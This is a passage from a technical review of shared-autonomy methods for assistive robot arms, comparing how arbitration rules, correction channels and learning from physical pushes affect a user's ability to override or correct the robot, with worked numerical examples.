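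In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues estimated the cost of finishing the task by assuming that the user would give no further input and the robot would complete it alone. This simplified the calculation and made it less sensitive to errors in the model of the user, but it left out the cost of any later disagreement between user and robot. Without input, the robot also kept moving towards the position with the lowest expected cost, so the user could not stop it by letting go of the stick.

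A user who keeps pushing toward a goal on the robot's list can normally prevail, because each opposing input shifts the robot's belief and therefore the sum. If she wants the spoon that is not on the list, no term in the sum represents it, and she can rely only on the penalty. In the 2015 study, participants grasped objects faster and with less input using this method than using a standard blending system, but they tended to prefer blending and mentioned control as the reason. This surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that users were happier when tasks took less time.

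### Why task success alone would ignore the user

Javdani and colleagues made the penalty for departing from the user's command optional. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) explained why a robot that may favour a different goal from the user's needs something like this penalty. If a person and a robot carry a table and push in opposite directions with equal force, the table does not move. A robot that maximises task success will give way to a partner who refuses to, since otherwise the task never ends. Pushing a joystick cannot block the arm in this way, because only the robot's actions move it. A robot that maximises task success alone will therefore go to the goal it rates highest and ignore the joystick.

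To fix this, they added an explicit penalty for disagreement, so the robot loses some reward at every step in which it appears to be heading for a different goal from the user's. The robot also estimates the user's adaptability, the probability that she will switch to its goal after seeing it disagree. If she seems likely to switch, a better goal justifies a few steps of disagreement. If she keeps pushing the same way, the estimate falls and the robot usually complies.

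In the experiment, the better goal was worth 11, the user's goal was worth 10, and each step of disagreement subtracted 0.32. If the user will never switch, insisting on the better goal gains 1 before that penalty, so it is worthwhile for up to three steps of disagreement (a penalty of 0.96) but not for four (1.28). This leaves out discounting of later rewards and any uncertainty about how the user reads the robot's motion. A stubborn user therefore prevails if there is enough distance left to travel, and loses if the robot is already within about three steps of its preferred goal. Similarly, in simulation, some users with zero adaptability began by pushing forward, which was consistent with either goal. By the time the robot had inferred that they were stubborn, it was close to the goal it rated higher and carried on.

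Fifty-one people then used a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers made the other one the better goal. In one group the robot always went to the better goal, in another it followed the user, and in the third it used the adaptive rule. Twelve of the 16 people with the adaptive robot steered to the better bottle in at least one of three trials, compared with two of the 17 whose robot followed them. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always went to the better goal. They did not trust it significantly less than the one that followed the user, but a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

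The participants also gave up very little, because the bottles were placed symmetrically and the choice between them was nearly arbitrary. People might react differently to a robot that steered them away from the food they wanted.

### Taking the closest acceptable action

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a method that needs no list of goals, model of the user or model of how the machine moves. A neural network learned by trial and error, with a person at the controls, to score each possible action from the sensor readings and the user's current command. Task reward was the only feedback. Among the actions that score well enough, the robot executes the one closest to the user's command. If it always took the action with the highest score, it could override her whenever her command was slightly less than optimal.

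The robot first shifts the scores so that the worst action scores 0. An action is acceptable if its score is at least (1 − *t*) times the best, where *t* is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Suppose a gripper is approaching a cup and the scores are 10 for forward, 8 for forward-left, 5 for left and 0 for back. With a tolerance of 0.3, the threshold is 7, so only forward and forward-left are acceptable. If the user pushes left, the robot moves forward-left. With a tolerance of 0.5, the threshold is 5, so the robot moves left as commanded. At a tolerance of 1 the robot obeys every command, and at 0 it takes only the best action.

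Blending dilutes every command that differs from the robot's, whereas this rule passes an acceptable command through unchanged. This may help a user who pushes weakly, because the rule can depend on which action she chose and not on how hard she pushed. But if she wants to move back, pushing harder won't help, because that action is below the threshold. Repeated pushes backwards could raise its score, since her command is one of the network's inputs, but only if the network learned during training that such pushes lead to reward, which the rule doesn't guarantee.

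According to Reddy and colleagues, the robot has to follow the user closely enough that she can see the effect of her commands and keep giving good ones, but it also has to depart from them when they are poor. Their system, which they presented as a proof of concept, uses the task reward to judge which commands are poor. If the reward omits something the user cares about, the robot can reject a command that was right for her.

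### Driving along a learned or designed path

Another approach avoids competing commands. The user drives the arm throughout, but the software sets which arm movements the stick controls. In *Learning to Map Degrees of Freedom for Assistive User Control*, Goldau and Frese (2021) trained a neural network to estimate from camera images which movements the user might want to command, and used these estimates to build the stick's control modes. The method in *Giving Sense to Inputs*, by Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft (2025), changes the mapping from a two-dimensional joystick to the arm's six-dimensional motion as the arm moves along a trajectory.

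Latent actions are a version of this idea learned from demonstrations. A neural network compresses each demonstrated arm movement into one or two numbers and learns to reconstruct the movement from them. The user then supplies these numbers with the stick. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh give the example of eating tofu with a single left-right control. At first, left and right move the fork towards the tofu. Once the robot is confident that the tofu is the goal, the same inputs change the angle of the fork so that the user can cut off a piece.

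With latent actions alone, the robot never opposes the user, but she can make only the movements that the network has learned, and any noise in her input reaches the fork. Jeon and colleagues therefore blended the learned control with assistance that pulls the arm towards each goal in proportion to the robot's belief in that goal and the arm's distance from it. Suppose the user's and robot's commands have equal weight, the robot is certain of the wrong morsel, and it commands 1 cm per second for each centimetre between the fork and that morsel. If the user's fastest command is 10 cm per second, the two commands cancel when the fork is 10 cm from the morsel, and she cannot move it further away until the robot's belief changes.

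The learned mapping can make matters worse. If left and right both adjust the fork's angle once the robot assigns a high probability to one morsel, the user may have no input that moves the fork towards another morsel or signals that the robot has the wrong one. Jeon and colleagues added a training term that rewards mappings that give the user an input towards each goal, whichever goal the robot currently rates most likely. The designer has to weigh this term against accuracy in reproducing the demonstrations. The term also covers only known goals, so the mapping may contain no movement that reaches a newly placed plate. For new goals, Jeon and colleagues reused what the robot had learned for familiar ones, without new demonstrations or retraining.

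Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) restrict the arm with rules that people can read and edit. *Shared Control Templates for Assistive Robotics* (2020) defines each skill as a series of stages, each with motion constraints and conditions for moving to the next. In a pouring skill, for example, one stage might hold the mouth of a bottle over a cup and let the stick control only the tilt. A pilot experiment covered three everyday activities. Quere later derived the mappings and constraints from demonstrations and let user input adapt the skill, in *Learning and designing shared control skills from demonstrations for assistive robots*. People with motor impairments have used the system in their homes and at the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for users of assistive technology.

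According to DLR's *Shared Control support for activities of daily living*, the user "always has control over the robot system even during task execution". This is true in that her input drives the task throughout. In the pouring example, she can tilt the bottle back at any time, and no software command opposes her. But if she notices that the cup is cracked and wants to move the bottle aside, she can't, because the joystick only controls tilt at this stage. To move the bottle aside, she has to leave the template, either through a transition that its designer included or by returning to ordinary joystick control.

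Choosing the wrong template has a similar effect, because the user's input then drives a task she did not want. The risk grows with the number of objects on the table. *Towards Shared Control in Clutter*, a DLR paper, reports a 45% average improvement in success rate in simulated scenes with up to ten possible tasks. Three users also completed all five tasks in a real scene. A pilot with three users gives little evidence of how often someone at home would get stuck with the wrong template.

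### Nudging commands towards demonstrations

*To the Noise and Back* (2023) adapted diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to shared autonomy. The network learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into a plausible action in small steps. The assistant adds some noise to the user's command, then runs the network to remove it. The noise blurs the details of the command, such as a slight error of aim, and the network replaces them with details typical of the demonstrations. Adding more noise increases conformity to the demonstrated behaviour but reduces fidelity to the user's intent, a trade-off that *FlashBack* (2025) describes.

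There is no explicit α in this method, but in a simple case one can be calculated. Let *k* be the fraction of the command's strength, measured as variance, that remains after adding noise, so that

noisy command = √k × command + √(1 − k) × noise.

Suppose that the demonstrated actions in this situation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the network has learned it perfectly. The average result is then a blend of the user's command and the average demonstrated action, and the user's share is

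ks² / (ks² + 1 − k).

In the same head-on conflict, the user is at +1, the average demonstration is at −1, and *k* is 0.8. If the demonstrators varied, with a standard deviation of 0.5, her share is 50% and on average the arm stands still. If they nearly all did the same thing, with a standard deviation of 0.1, her share is about 4% and the arm moves against her at 92% of full speed. So with the same amount of noise, she has the most authority where the demonstrators differed and very little where they agreed.

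This is sensible if her command was a mistake. It works against her if she has a reason that the demonstrators did not, such as wanting to return a cup to the cabinet when it is halfway to her mouth because it is dirty. Repeating the command doesn't help much, because the basic method treats each command separately. She gains more control only if the arm reaches a position where the demonstrations were more varied. In positions that the demonstrations never covered, the network has no reliable basis for its changes.

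Randomness can also make the arm harder to correct. The network in the 2023 method adds fresh noise at every step of noise removal, and *FlashBack* notes that this can push the result into an undesirable kind of action. If the demonstrators sometimes reached for the cup and sometimes for the bottle, two identical pushes toward the space between the objects could produce different movements. That makes it hard for a user to learn how to correct the arm. *FlashBack* uses a consistency model, a network that learns to reach in a few steps what a slower one reaches in many. It also describes DexterityGen, an alternative that adds no noise to the user's command and searches for a generated motion that matches her intention. In both systems, the available motions still come from training data.

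This kind of research is recent but growing. Hagenow and colleagues classify only 10 of the papers in their survey as generative modelling, while more than three times as many use blending.

| Rule | What decides the movement | Can a determined user prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear blending | Average of the two commands | With a full push, if the robot's share is below a half; with a half-strength push, if it is below a third |
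| Blending with break-away (Muelling and colleagues) | Average, with a larger user share in a large disagreement | Yes, if the system registers the disagreement |
| Hindsight optimisation (Javdani and colleagues) | Lowest expected cost over all listed goals | Usually, once the belief shifts; for an unlisted goal, only if the penalty is large enough |
| Disagreement penalty (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | Value of the better goal against the cost of disagreeing | Usually, unless the arm is already near the goal it rates higher |
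| Closest acceptable action (Reddy and colleagues) | The user's command, if it scores well enough | Only within the tolerance |
| Latent actions and templates | The user's input, through a restricted mapping | Yes, along the movements that the mapping includes |
| Diffusion | The user's command, shifted towards demonstrated actions | More easily where demonstrators varied, hardly at all where they agreed |

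## How can a user correct a robot that is already doing the task?

Most of the arbitration rules in the last section assume that the user keeps steering. In other designs, the robot does the whole task and the user intervenes only when she sees something wrong. This saves her effort, but she needs a way to change one feature of the motion without taking over the rest.

Suppose a robot arm is bringing a piece of strawberry to a user's mouth on a fork. The fork is heading 3 cm too far to her right, and she is still chewing the previous bite. She wants it to arrive further left and a little later, and she would rather not steer it herself.

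### Adding an offset to the robot's plan

Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability*, treat a correction as something the user adds to the robot's plan:

x = x_n + δy

Here x_n is the nominal state, which is the state the robot would be in at that moment if left alone, and δy is the user's offset. The state can include position, the force on a surface or the speed of a tool. The designer chooses which of these the user can change. For the fork, the designer might allow sideways and vertical offsets but lock the tilt, so that a slip of the hand can't tip the strawberry off.

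The offset behaves like a damped spring. It grows to a size set by the user's push, smoothly enough to filter out jitter, and fades to zero when she lets go. If the largest sideways offset is 5 cm, she needs a 60% push to move the fork 3 cm to the left. If she can manage only a 50% push, the fork moves 2.5 cm, which is slightly too little but in the right direction. Under blending, the same push could leave the fork moving away from her mouth. However, with an offset she has to hold the push until the fork arrives.

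The same device changes the timing. When the user pushes against the direction of travel, the robot follows its path at a fraction of its normal speed:

speed = 1 + γ(v · f)

In this formula, v is the direction of travel, f is the user's push (at most 1), and γ is a number that the designer sets. With γ at 2, a half-strength push straight back gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the fork stops. A full push gives −1, and the fork retraces its path at normal speed. Someone limited to half strength could hold the fork still while she chews but could not reverse it. Raising γ to 4 would let her reverse it, but an accidental quarter-strength push back would then stop the fork. Pushing forward never speeds the robot up, because Hagenow and colleagues assumed that it already runs near its maximum speed.

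### Rolling out a bubble

Hagenow and colleagues designed this method for aircraft manufacturing, not feeding. Their main example is composite layup, in which a worker presses sheets of material onto a curved surface without trapping air.

The robot moves a roller across the sheet in a series of passes. When the technician notices a bubble behind the roller, she pushes the input device against the direction of travel, and the roller slows, stops and backs up along its path. At the bubble, she can push towards the surface to increase the force, or shift the path sideways. Once the bubble has gone, she releases the device, her corrections gradually fade, and the roller resumes its planned pass. Throughout, the software keeps the roller square to the surface and prevents her from driving it off the edge. She can also correct in advance, for example by moving the roller before it reaches a crease.

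Six people aged 20 to 27 from a university campus tried the method on a mock-up of this task, on rivet insertion and on polishing. They also did each task by hand and with a form of divisible control, in which they steered the tool's position and the robot handled its orientation. The researchers deliberately put faults in the robot's plan, such as a 3 mm misalignment of two rivets and a layup pass that would leave a crease.

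In the layup task, participants gave input for an average of 14.7 seconds with the corrective method, compared with 46.5 seconds with divisible control and 45.9 seconds by hand. But the whole task took longer with the corrective method, at 118.6 seconds, compared with 82.7 seconds with divisible control and 47.2 seconds by hand. Some of the extra time came from the researchers slowing the robot to give people time to notice problems. On the other two tasks, the corrective method took less total time than divisible control. The paper's text says it tended to be faster than divisible control on every task, which is inconsistent with the paper's layup times. Quality was similar across methods for polishing and layup.

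The study had six participants and reported only descriptive statistics, and the faults were always in the same places. The saving in effort depends on how good the robot's plan is. *A System for Human-Robot Teaming through End-User Programming and Shared Autonomy* (Hagenow, Gleicher and colleagues, 2024) describes a later sanding system that used the same kind of correction. Even with a well-tuned plan, the operator had to make corrections for most of the run, and sanding the first part of one piece took 21 minutes. A factory worker might accept that, but a user who chose an automatic arm because steering exhausts her would gain much less.

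### One input for several corrections

The layup device had three axes, but many users of assistive arms have only one reliable input. If that input can control only one thing at a time, the user has to go back to switching modes to correct the fork. In *Informing Real-time Corrections in Corrective Shared Autonomy Through Expert Demonstrations*, Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021) use software to select what a single knob changes.

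The method assumes that differences in how experts do a task on different occasions show which corrections the task is likely to need. The software lines up several demonstrations in time and averages them to get the nominal motion. At each moment, it uses principal component analysis to find the combination of variables along which the demonstrations differ most. Because centimetres and newtons aren't comparable, the designer first divides each variable by its expected range.

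In one test, the robot cleaned marker and paint from a curved panel. Where the paint was hard to remove, the demonstrators had pressed harder, spun the pad faster and moved it more slowly. One combination of these changes accounted for 86% of the variation in the demonstrations, so turning the knob clockwise made all three changes at once. The knob's normal range covered three standard deviations of the demonstrations. Beyond that range the knob became harder to turn, but the user could keep turning it to make a larger correction.

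Nine people used the system. With the knob, they removed about 90% of the colour, compared with 77% for the robot alone. All nine also used a separate button to back up for at least one extra pass. The researchers had made the demonstrations themselves and varied the paint on purpose, so the analysis recovered a pattern they had put there. Demonstrations by people simply doing their job might not reduce to one combination so neatly.

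This helps someone with one usable input, because a single movement can make a useful change in several variables without switching between them. Suppose the arm has recorded several caregivers feeding the user. When she was tired, they brought the fork in more slowly and stopped it further from her lips. Her one input could then make feeding gentler by changing both speed and distance. If the stopping distance had a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the normal range would let her add up to 1.5 cm, or three standard deviations.

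The same input couldn't fix a fork that is 3 cm too far to the right. If every caregiver aimed at the middle of her mouth, the recordings contain no sideways variation, so the software can't learn a sideways correction. Pushing past the normal range doesn't help, because it only gives her more of the same combination. Hagenow and colleagues acknowledge this limit for changes such as a new obstacle in the path. A less common correction can also fall outside the main combination. In their second task, the distance from an obstacle fell mostly into a second combination, which accounted for 15% of the variation, so they gave participants a three-axis device.

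The input device also affects how a user can make corrections. The knob is continuous and has a motor that pushes back. A sip-and-puff straw sends a preset signal, so it would need another way to set the size of the correction, perhaps the length of the puff. If the learned combination changes during the motion, the user has to know what her input does at each moment, which may require a display.

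### Corrections in words

A user who can speak could say "a bit to the left". The software then has to turn the phrase into a change in the robot's motion, which researchers have done in several ways.

*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) matches the user's phrase to a set of corrections that the designers defined in advance, then uses a motion planner to find a movement that satisfies it. This method needs little data, but it works only for the listed corrections and requires a full model of the surroundings. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* maps the user's sentence to a change in the planner's cost function. For example, "Keep away from my glasses" could become a penalty on paths near the user's face. In *Yell At Your Robot*, a high-level program chooses among skills that respond to language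 to carry out the task, and remarks such as "move a bit to the left" change its choices while the robot works.

With all three, the software determines how far "a bit" is. If the fork needs to move 3 cm and the software moves it 2 cm per request, one request leaves it 1 cm short and two move it 1 cm too far.

LILAC, the system in *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by letting the user's words change what the joystick does. It builds on the latent actions described in the last section. The user says what task she wants done, and the joystick then moves the arm in ways suited to that task. When she says "to the left", the joystick's axes switch to movements that fit the correction. She pushes until the fork is in line with her mouth, then presses a button to drop the correction and return to the original controls. Because she drives the arm throughout, LILAC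 gives her more precision than a robot that acts on the phrase alone, but she needs both a voice and a hand to use it.

To interpret a phrase, LILAC looks up the most similar one in its training data. It also uses a language model, GPT-3, to classify whether the phrase depends on the objects in the scene, as "towards the blue marker" does. If the phrase doesn't, as with "tilt down a little bit", LILAC ignores where the objects are. It can therefore learn "to the left" from one example instead of needing one for every arrangement of the table.

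Twelve university students each tried three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer by a small knob or sliding a book onto a shelf. They used three systems: LILAC, the same kind of joystick control but without corrections, and a robot that tried to do the task alone after one instruction. LILAC had significantly higher success rates for grasping, moving the object and completing the task, and participants rated it significantly higher on six of seven questions. The autonomous robot had learned from 50 demonstrations, far fewer than such systems usually need. The study therefore shows that corrections help when data is scarce, but it is weaker evidence about how they compare with a well-trained robot.

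Some participants soon stopped using the task controls and did most of the work in correction mode, moving one axis at a time. This is close to ordinary mode switching, except that the user speaks instead of pressing a button. LILAC also interprets each phrase in isolation, so it can't handle "undo that" or "no, the other way".

### What newer models have added

Recent robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. These models accept a wide range of instructions, but they may not accept corrections mid-movement. *ReSteer* (2026), which measures how well such models respond to instructions, leaves spoken or written corrections during use to future work.

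Much of the progress in 2026 has been in using corrections between attempts. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the system checks each step of a task from camera images. If a step fails, the user can say something like "grasp the cup from the top", and the system rewrites its stored skill and generates a new program. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people type corrections to teach the robot preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The robot updates its learned objective after each correction, so the change appears in the next round and persists. Either method could improve the next bite for the user with the fork, but the current bite would still arrive 3 cm off.

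*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) uses velocity commands rather than words to correct the robot during the movement. The robot's model produces movements as a sequence of coded actions, and the method inserts the user's command into that sequence. In one experiment, researchers gave the robot an ambiguous instruction to pick up "the block" and steered it towards one block for a second. They also inserted commands when the robot was following an instruction wrongly. A user could similarly name a food and then steer the arm if it reached for the wrong piece.

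### Correcting without a command

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit control" for when a robot acts autonomously but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour, much as a caregiver who sees someone chewing waits without being told. The paper examines two feeding systems.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that times the bites a feeding robot offers. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a microphone against her throat. A small neural network uses one second of sensor data at a time to predict the time until her next bite. If the prediction is under a threshold, six seconds by default, the fork advances. Otherwise, it stops. A user who wants a more cautious robot can lower the threshold.

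The predictions are fairly rough, with an average error of 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the mean. At the default threshold, the software's choice to move or stop matched what people had chosen with a button 67% of the time, while a robot that never moved would have matched about 60%. However, many timings are acceptable for a bite, and the fork can stop again as soon as the user starts to chew. Fifteen people without impairments compared WAFFLE with a robot that waited for an open mouth and one that fed them every 45 seconds. When they ate alone, they felt about as much in control with WAFFLE as with the open-mouth signal, and WAFFLE took less physical effort.

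The other system, CRAFTT, uses a camera to track facial expressions, head movement and gaze as signs of discomfort. It adjusts how fast the fork approaches and how far from the mouth it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments compared it with a robot that did not adapt.

Gupta and colleagues analysed participants' comments on both systems. Everyone who mentioned workload said it was lower. Participants said they felt in control because the robot seemed to respond to them in 11 of the 15 comments about control for WAFFLE and 13 of the 15 for CRAFTT. The CRAFTT participants did not know which version was adapting. Some liked the adapting version because it was faster and others because it was slower, and the system had in fact settled on different behaviour for different people.

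Others wanted an explicit signal, and one WAFFLE participant preferred the open-mouth method for that reason. Another said that delaying the robot meant "coming up with something" to influence it. A third had to watch the robot more closely when the sensors missed some chewing. Some people felt they had to sit unnaturally still to keep the fork moving.

These findings are about users' sense of control, which Gupta and colleagues define as the user's impression that her behaviour meaningfully influences the robot. A user can have that impression without being able to make the robot do a particular thing. One CRAFTT participant felt able to stop the robot by reacting, although the system was designed to adjust its speed and distance. The counts cover only people who raised the topic, one person coded the comments for each system, and some of the authors had helped build the systems. Only two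 participants, both in the WAFFLE study, had motor impairments. Both liked WAFFLE, and they chose opposite ends of the threshold scale.

WAFFLE also stops responding to the user's movements just before the fork reaches the mouth. In the first trial, people opened their mouths as the fork approached, and that movement made the robot stop. For the two participants with impairments, Padmanabha and colleagues therefore had the robot complete the motion once it was within 5 cm of the mouth, so chewing or turning to speak no longer makes it pause over that distance.

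### The same bite through each channel

The studies used different robots, tasks and people, so a comparison has to rely mainly on how each channel works. If a fork is 20 cm from the user's mouth and moving towards it at 5 cm per second, she has four seconds to correct it. A joystick correction starts to take effect at once. If she needs two seconds to say "a bit to the left", half of that time passes before the robot can respond, and speaking is difficult with her mouth full. WAFFLE can detect chewing without any effort from her, but chewing doesn't indicate which way the fork should move.

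| Channel | Speed | Precision for the fork | Effort | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-axis offset | Immediate | High, in the directions the designer allows | Holding a push until the fork arrives | Move a stick accurately in several directions |
| One learned input | Immediate | Good for pace or distance if demonstrations varied in them; none for variables that stayed the same | One movement, no switching | Control one input, ideally by degrees |
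| Speech alone | After the phrase and its processing | Depends on how far the software moves for "a bit" | Low, unless she has to repeat it | Speak clearly, even while eating |
| Speech and joystick | After the phrase, then immediate | High, because she sets the distance | A phrase, then steering | Speak and use a stick |
| Natural behaviour | About a second of sensor data in WAFFLE | Timing in WAFFLE; speed and distance in CRAFTT | Almost none when it works, vigilance when it doesn't | Produce signals the sensors can read |

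The methods in the last row require less physical ability than the others, but they still require some. WAFFLE learned from people without impairments, and large head movements pause it, so the fork might rarely reach a user with involuntary head movements. CRAFTT could similarly misread someone whose condition affects her facial muscles.

Gupta and colleagues suggest combining implicit and explicit controls, which could help a user who has only one input. If sensors handle the wait while she chews, the designer can use her input to move the fork left and right instead. This sideways control would have to keep working over the last 5 cm, where a sideways error matters most and WAFFLE no longer responds to her.

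## What should the robot learn from a correction?

With the offset method in the last section, a correction fades when the user lets go. If the fork arrives 3 cm too far to the right at one bite, it will do the same at the next, so she has to repeat her push every time. A robot that learned from the first push could spare her the rest. It would have to infer which effects of the push she wanted and how long she wants them to last.

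### Yielding to a push or learning from it

In much of the research on this question, people correct the arm by pushing it. Robots usually respond with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. The user can push the arm aside, but when she lets go, it returns to the path and carries on as before. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) says that shared control also lets a user correct the robot's motion temporarily without changing its long-term behaviour.

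Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that people often push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. If so, the push is evidence about the robot's objective, the numerical measure of a good movement that its planner optimises. Their arm still yields to the push. Meanwhile, the software spreads the push smoothly along the planned path, keeping both ends fixed, and takes the bent path as an estimate of what the user wants. It compares the two paths on a list of features, such as a cup's height above the table, and adjusts the cost of each feature:

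θ′ = θ − η(Φ_corrected − Φ_original)

Here Φ measures the features of a path, θ holds their costs, and η sets how much one push can change them. If the corrected path has less of a feature, that feature becomes more costly. The robot then plans a new path with the new costs and follows it until the next push. (Losey and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign because their weights are rewards.)

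A robot that learns costs from a correction, instead of just keeping the bent path, can apply the correction elsewhere. If the user pushes the arm closer to one table, the arm will also move closer to a second table later in the task. In a simulation where the user wanted a cup kept away from a laptop, the robot that learned costs avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections, because each one mainly changed the path near where it was made.

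Losey and colleagues' update rule keeps only a single best estimate of the objective. Keeping a probability for every possible objective, as the systems in earlier sections do for goals, would be better but takes too long to compute during a push. In a simulation simple enough to run a fuller calculation, the update rule's normalised regret (how far the robot fell short of the best behaviour) was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the fuller calculation.

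Ten people then tried the method on a Kinova arm that was carrying a cup wrongly. In one task it tilted the cup, in another it held the cup too high, and in a third it passed over a laptop. People pushed significantly more gently and for less time when the robot learned from their pushes than when it only yielded to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the yielding robot. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

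The experiment made learning easy. In each task, the robot had to learn only how much one feature mattered, so it could misjudge that feature's importance but could not pick the wrong feature. The researchers also showed participants the path they should teach.

### The cup and the laptop

With two unknown costs, the robot can learn something the user never meant. Suppose it is carrying a cup past a laptop, η is 2, and the costs of height and of distance from the laptop both start at 0. The user wants the cup lower and pushes it from 0.5 m to 0.3 m above the table. The new cost of height is

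0 − 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Her push isn't perfectly straight, so it also brings the cup from 0.6 m to 0.5 m from the laptop. The same rule gives distance from the laptop a cost of

0 − 2 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.2.

The robot now treats being far from the laptop as something to avoid. With these costs, it would raise the cup by up to 5 cm if that brought the cup 10 cm closer to the laptop, since both changes are worth 0.02. (The real system scales each feature and adds it up over the whole path, but single numbers are enough to show the problem.)

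To undo the mistake, the user has to push the cup 10 cm away from the laptop without changing its height. If the cup also rises 5 cm, the penalty for height falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which partly erases what she wanted to teach the robot.

### Learning one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues reduce these mistakes by assuming that the user means to change only one feature at a time. The robot updates only the cost of the feature that changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.2 and distance from the laptop by 0.1, so the height cost becomes 0.4 and the laptop cost stays at 0. The user can still change another feature a moment later.

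The largest change isn't always the intended one. If the push had lowered the cup by 10 cm and moved it 15 cm closer to the laptop, the robot would have learned a laptop cost of 0.3 and nothing about height. The result also depends on how the designer scales the features, because metres of height and degrees of tilt have no natural common unit. If the user wants two changes at once, the robot learns only one of them from the correction.

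A simulated user who tended to pull the cup towards herself by accident had to correct the robot during an average of 3.56 time steps with this rule, and 5.24 when the robot updated every feature. The two methods performed the same when the simulated user pushed perfectly.

The results with people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high in one task, and both too high and at the wrong angle in another. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction when it learned one feature at a time than when it updated every feature at once. It also learned a more accurate cost function this way when both features were wrong. When only height was wrong, learning one feature at a time better preserved the cup's angle but was less accurate for height. The force people used and the time they spent pushing did not differ significantly between the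 two methods. Participants felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes when the robot learned one feature at a time, but they did not find undoing them significantly easier.

The robot could also interpret several pushes together. If the user pushes the cup down, with some sideways motion, and then pushes it sideways away from the laptop, the second push suggests that the sideways motion in the first was a slip. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes a method that accounts for such connections, whereas the update above treats each push as separate evidence.

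### When no known feature explains the push

One-at-a-time learning still assumes that the user's reason for pushing is on the robot's list of features. Suppose height is the only feature on the list, and the user twists the cup to keep the coffee from spilling. If the cup sinks a little as she twists it, the robot infers that she wants it lower. The same problem occurs when the user's goal is missing from the robot's list of goals.

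Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, test for this by asking how efficient the push was. The software finds the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, then calculates

confidence = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where *u* is the user's push, *u\** is the smallest sufficient one, *k* is the number of input dimensions and λ is the weight on her effort. If she pushes with a force of 10 and a force of 9 straight down would have lowered the cup as much, the difference between the squares is 19. If she pushes mostly sideways and a force of 3 would have been enough, the difference is 91, so the robot's confidence is about a fifth as high.

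The robot converts this confidence into a probability that its features explain the push, then multiplies the update by that probability. In the cup example, the height cost would be 0.36 instead of 0.4 with a probability of 0.9, and 0.04 with a probability of 0.1. To set this conversion, the researchers recorded pushes from people they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the features could explain.

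The test can also help with slips along known features, because Bobu and colleagues calculate confidence separately for each feature. In the cup and laptop example, the push moved the cup two units down for every unit sideways. If force is proportional to movement, the squared push is 5. Lowering the cup alone would have needed 4, and moving it towards the laptop alone would have needed 1. The wasted effort is therefore 1 for height and 4 for the laptop, so the robot is four times as confident about height. It would still learn something about the laptop, but less than under the original rule.

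In one example, a person corrected an arm to keep a mug upright, but the arm could learn preferences only about height. The ordinary rule gave height a cost that the person had not intended, and the arm's path began to oscillate. With the confidence test, the robot learned much less from the same kind of push and moved smoothly. When the person did want the mug lower, both methods learned the right cost.

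Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided an arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. When they steered around a laptop and the robot's list of features included distance from the laptop, the software identified that feature with high confidence. In a simulated demonstration, the arm kept the cup away from a person's body, but distance from the body was not on the list. The software spread probability across all its candidate objectives and had low confidence in each.

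The test fails when a known feature explains the push fairly well. A user might press a cup straight down because she wants it further from a lamp, but if the robot's only feature is height, the push would look like an efficient way to request a lower cup. Bobu and colleagues expect this confusion to become more common as the list of features grows, because a longer list can explain almost any single push. Only many varied corrections would then reveal that a feature is missing.

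A robot that learns little from a push it can't explain avoids learning a false lesson, but it still won't know to keep the coffee upright. For assistive robots, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it may be appropriate to dismiss such a correction and carry on with the task. For collaborative tasks, such as carrying an object together, they suggest that the robot could stop and ask. Asking seems better for an assistive arm too, at least when the user keeps making the same unexplained push, because otherwise they will have to go on repeating it.

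### Recognising a task from earlier days

The methods described so far learn during a single movement. But one person may use an assistive arm for years, opening the same fridge and picking up the same cup many times. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses this repetition to learn tasks without a list of goals or features.

SARI uses three neural networks. The first compresses the user's inputs so far into a few numbers that represent the task. The second uses those numbers and the arm's position to predict her next command, based on her earlier attempts. The third estimates whether her latest input resembles anything in those attempts. To train the third network, the software creates examples of unfamiliar behaviour by distorting real attempts. This network's output becomes the blending weight, so the robot takes over more of the motion in a familiar task and returns control to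 the user in an unfamiliar one. Between uses, the software adds each new attempt to its record and retrains the networks.

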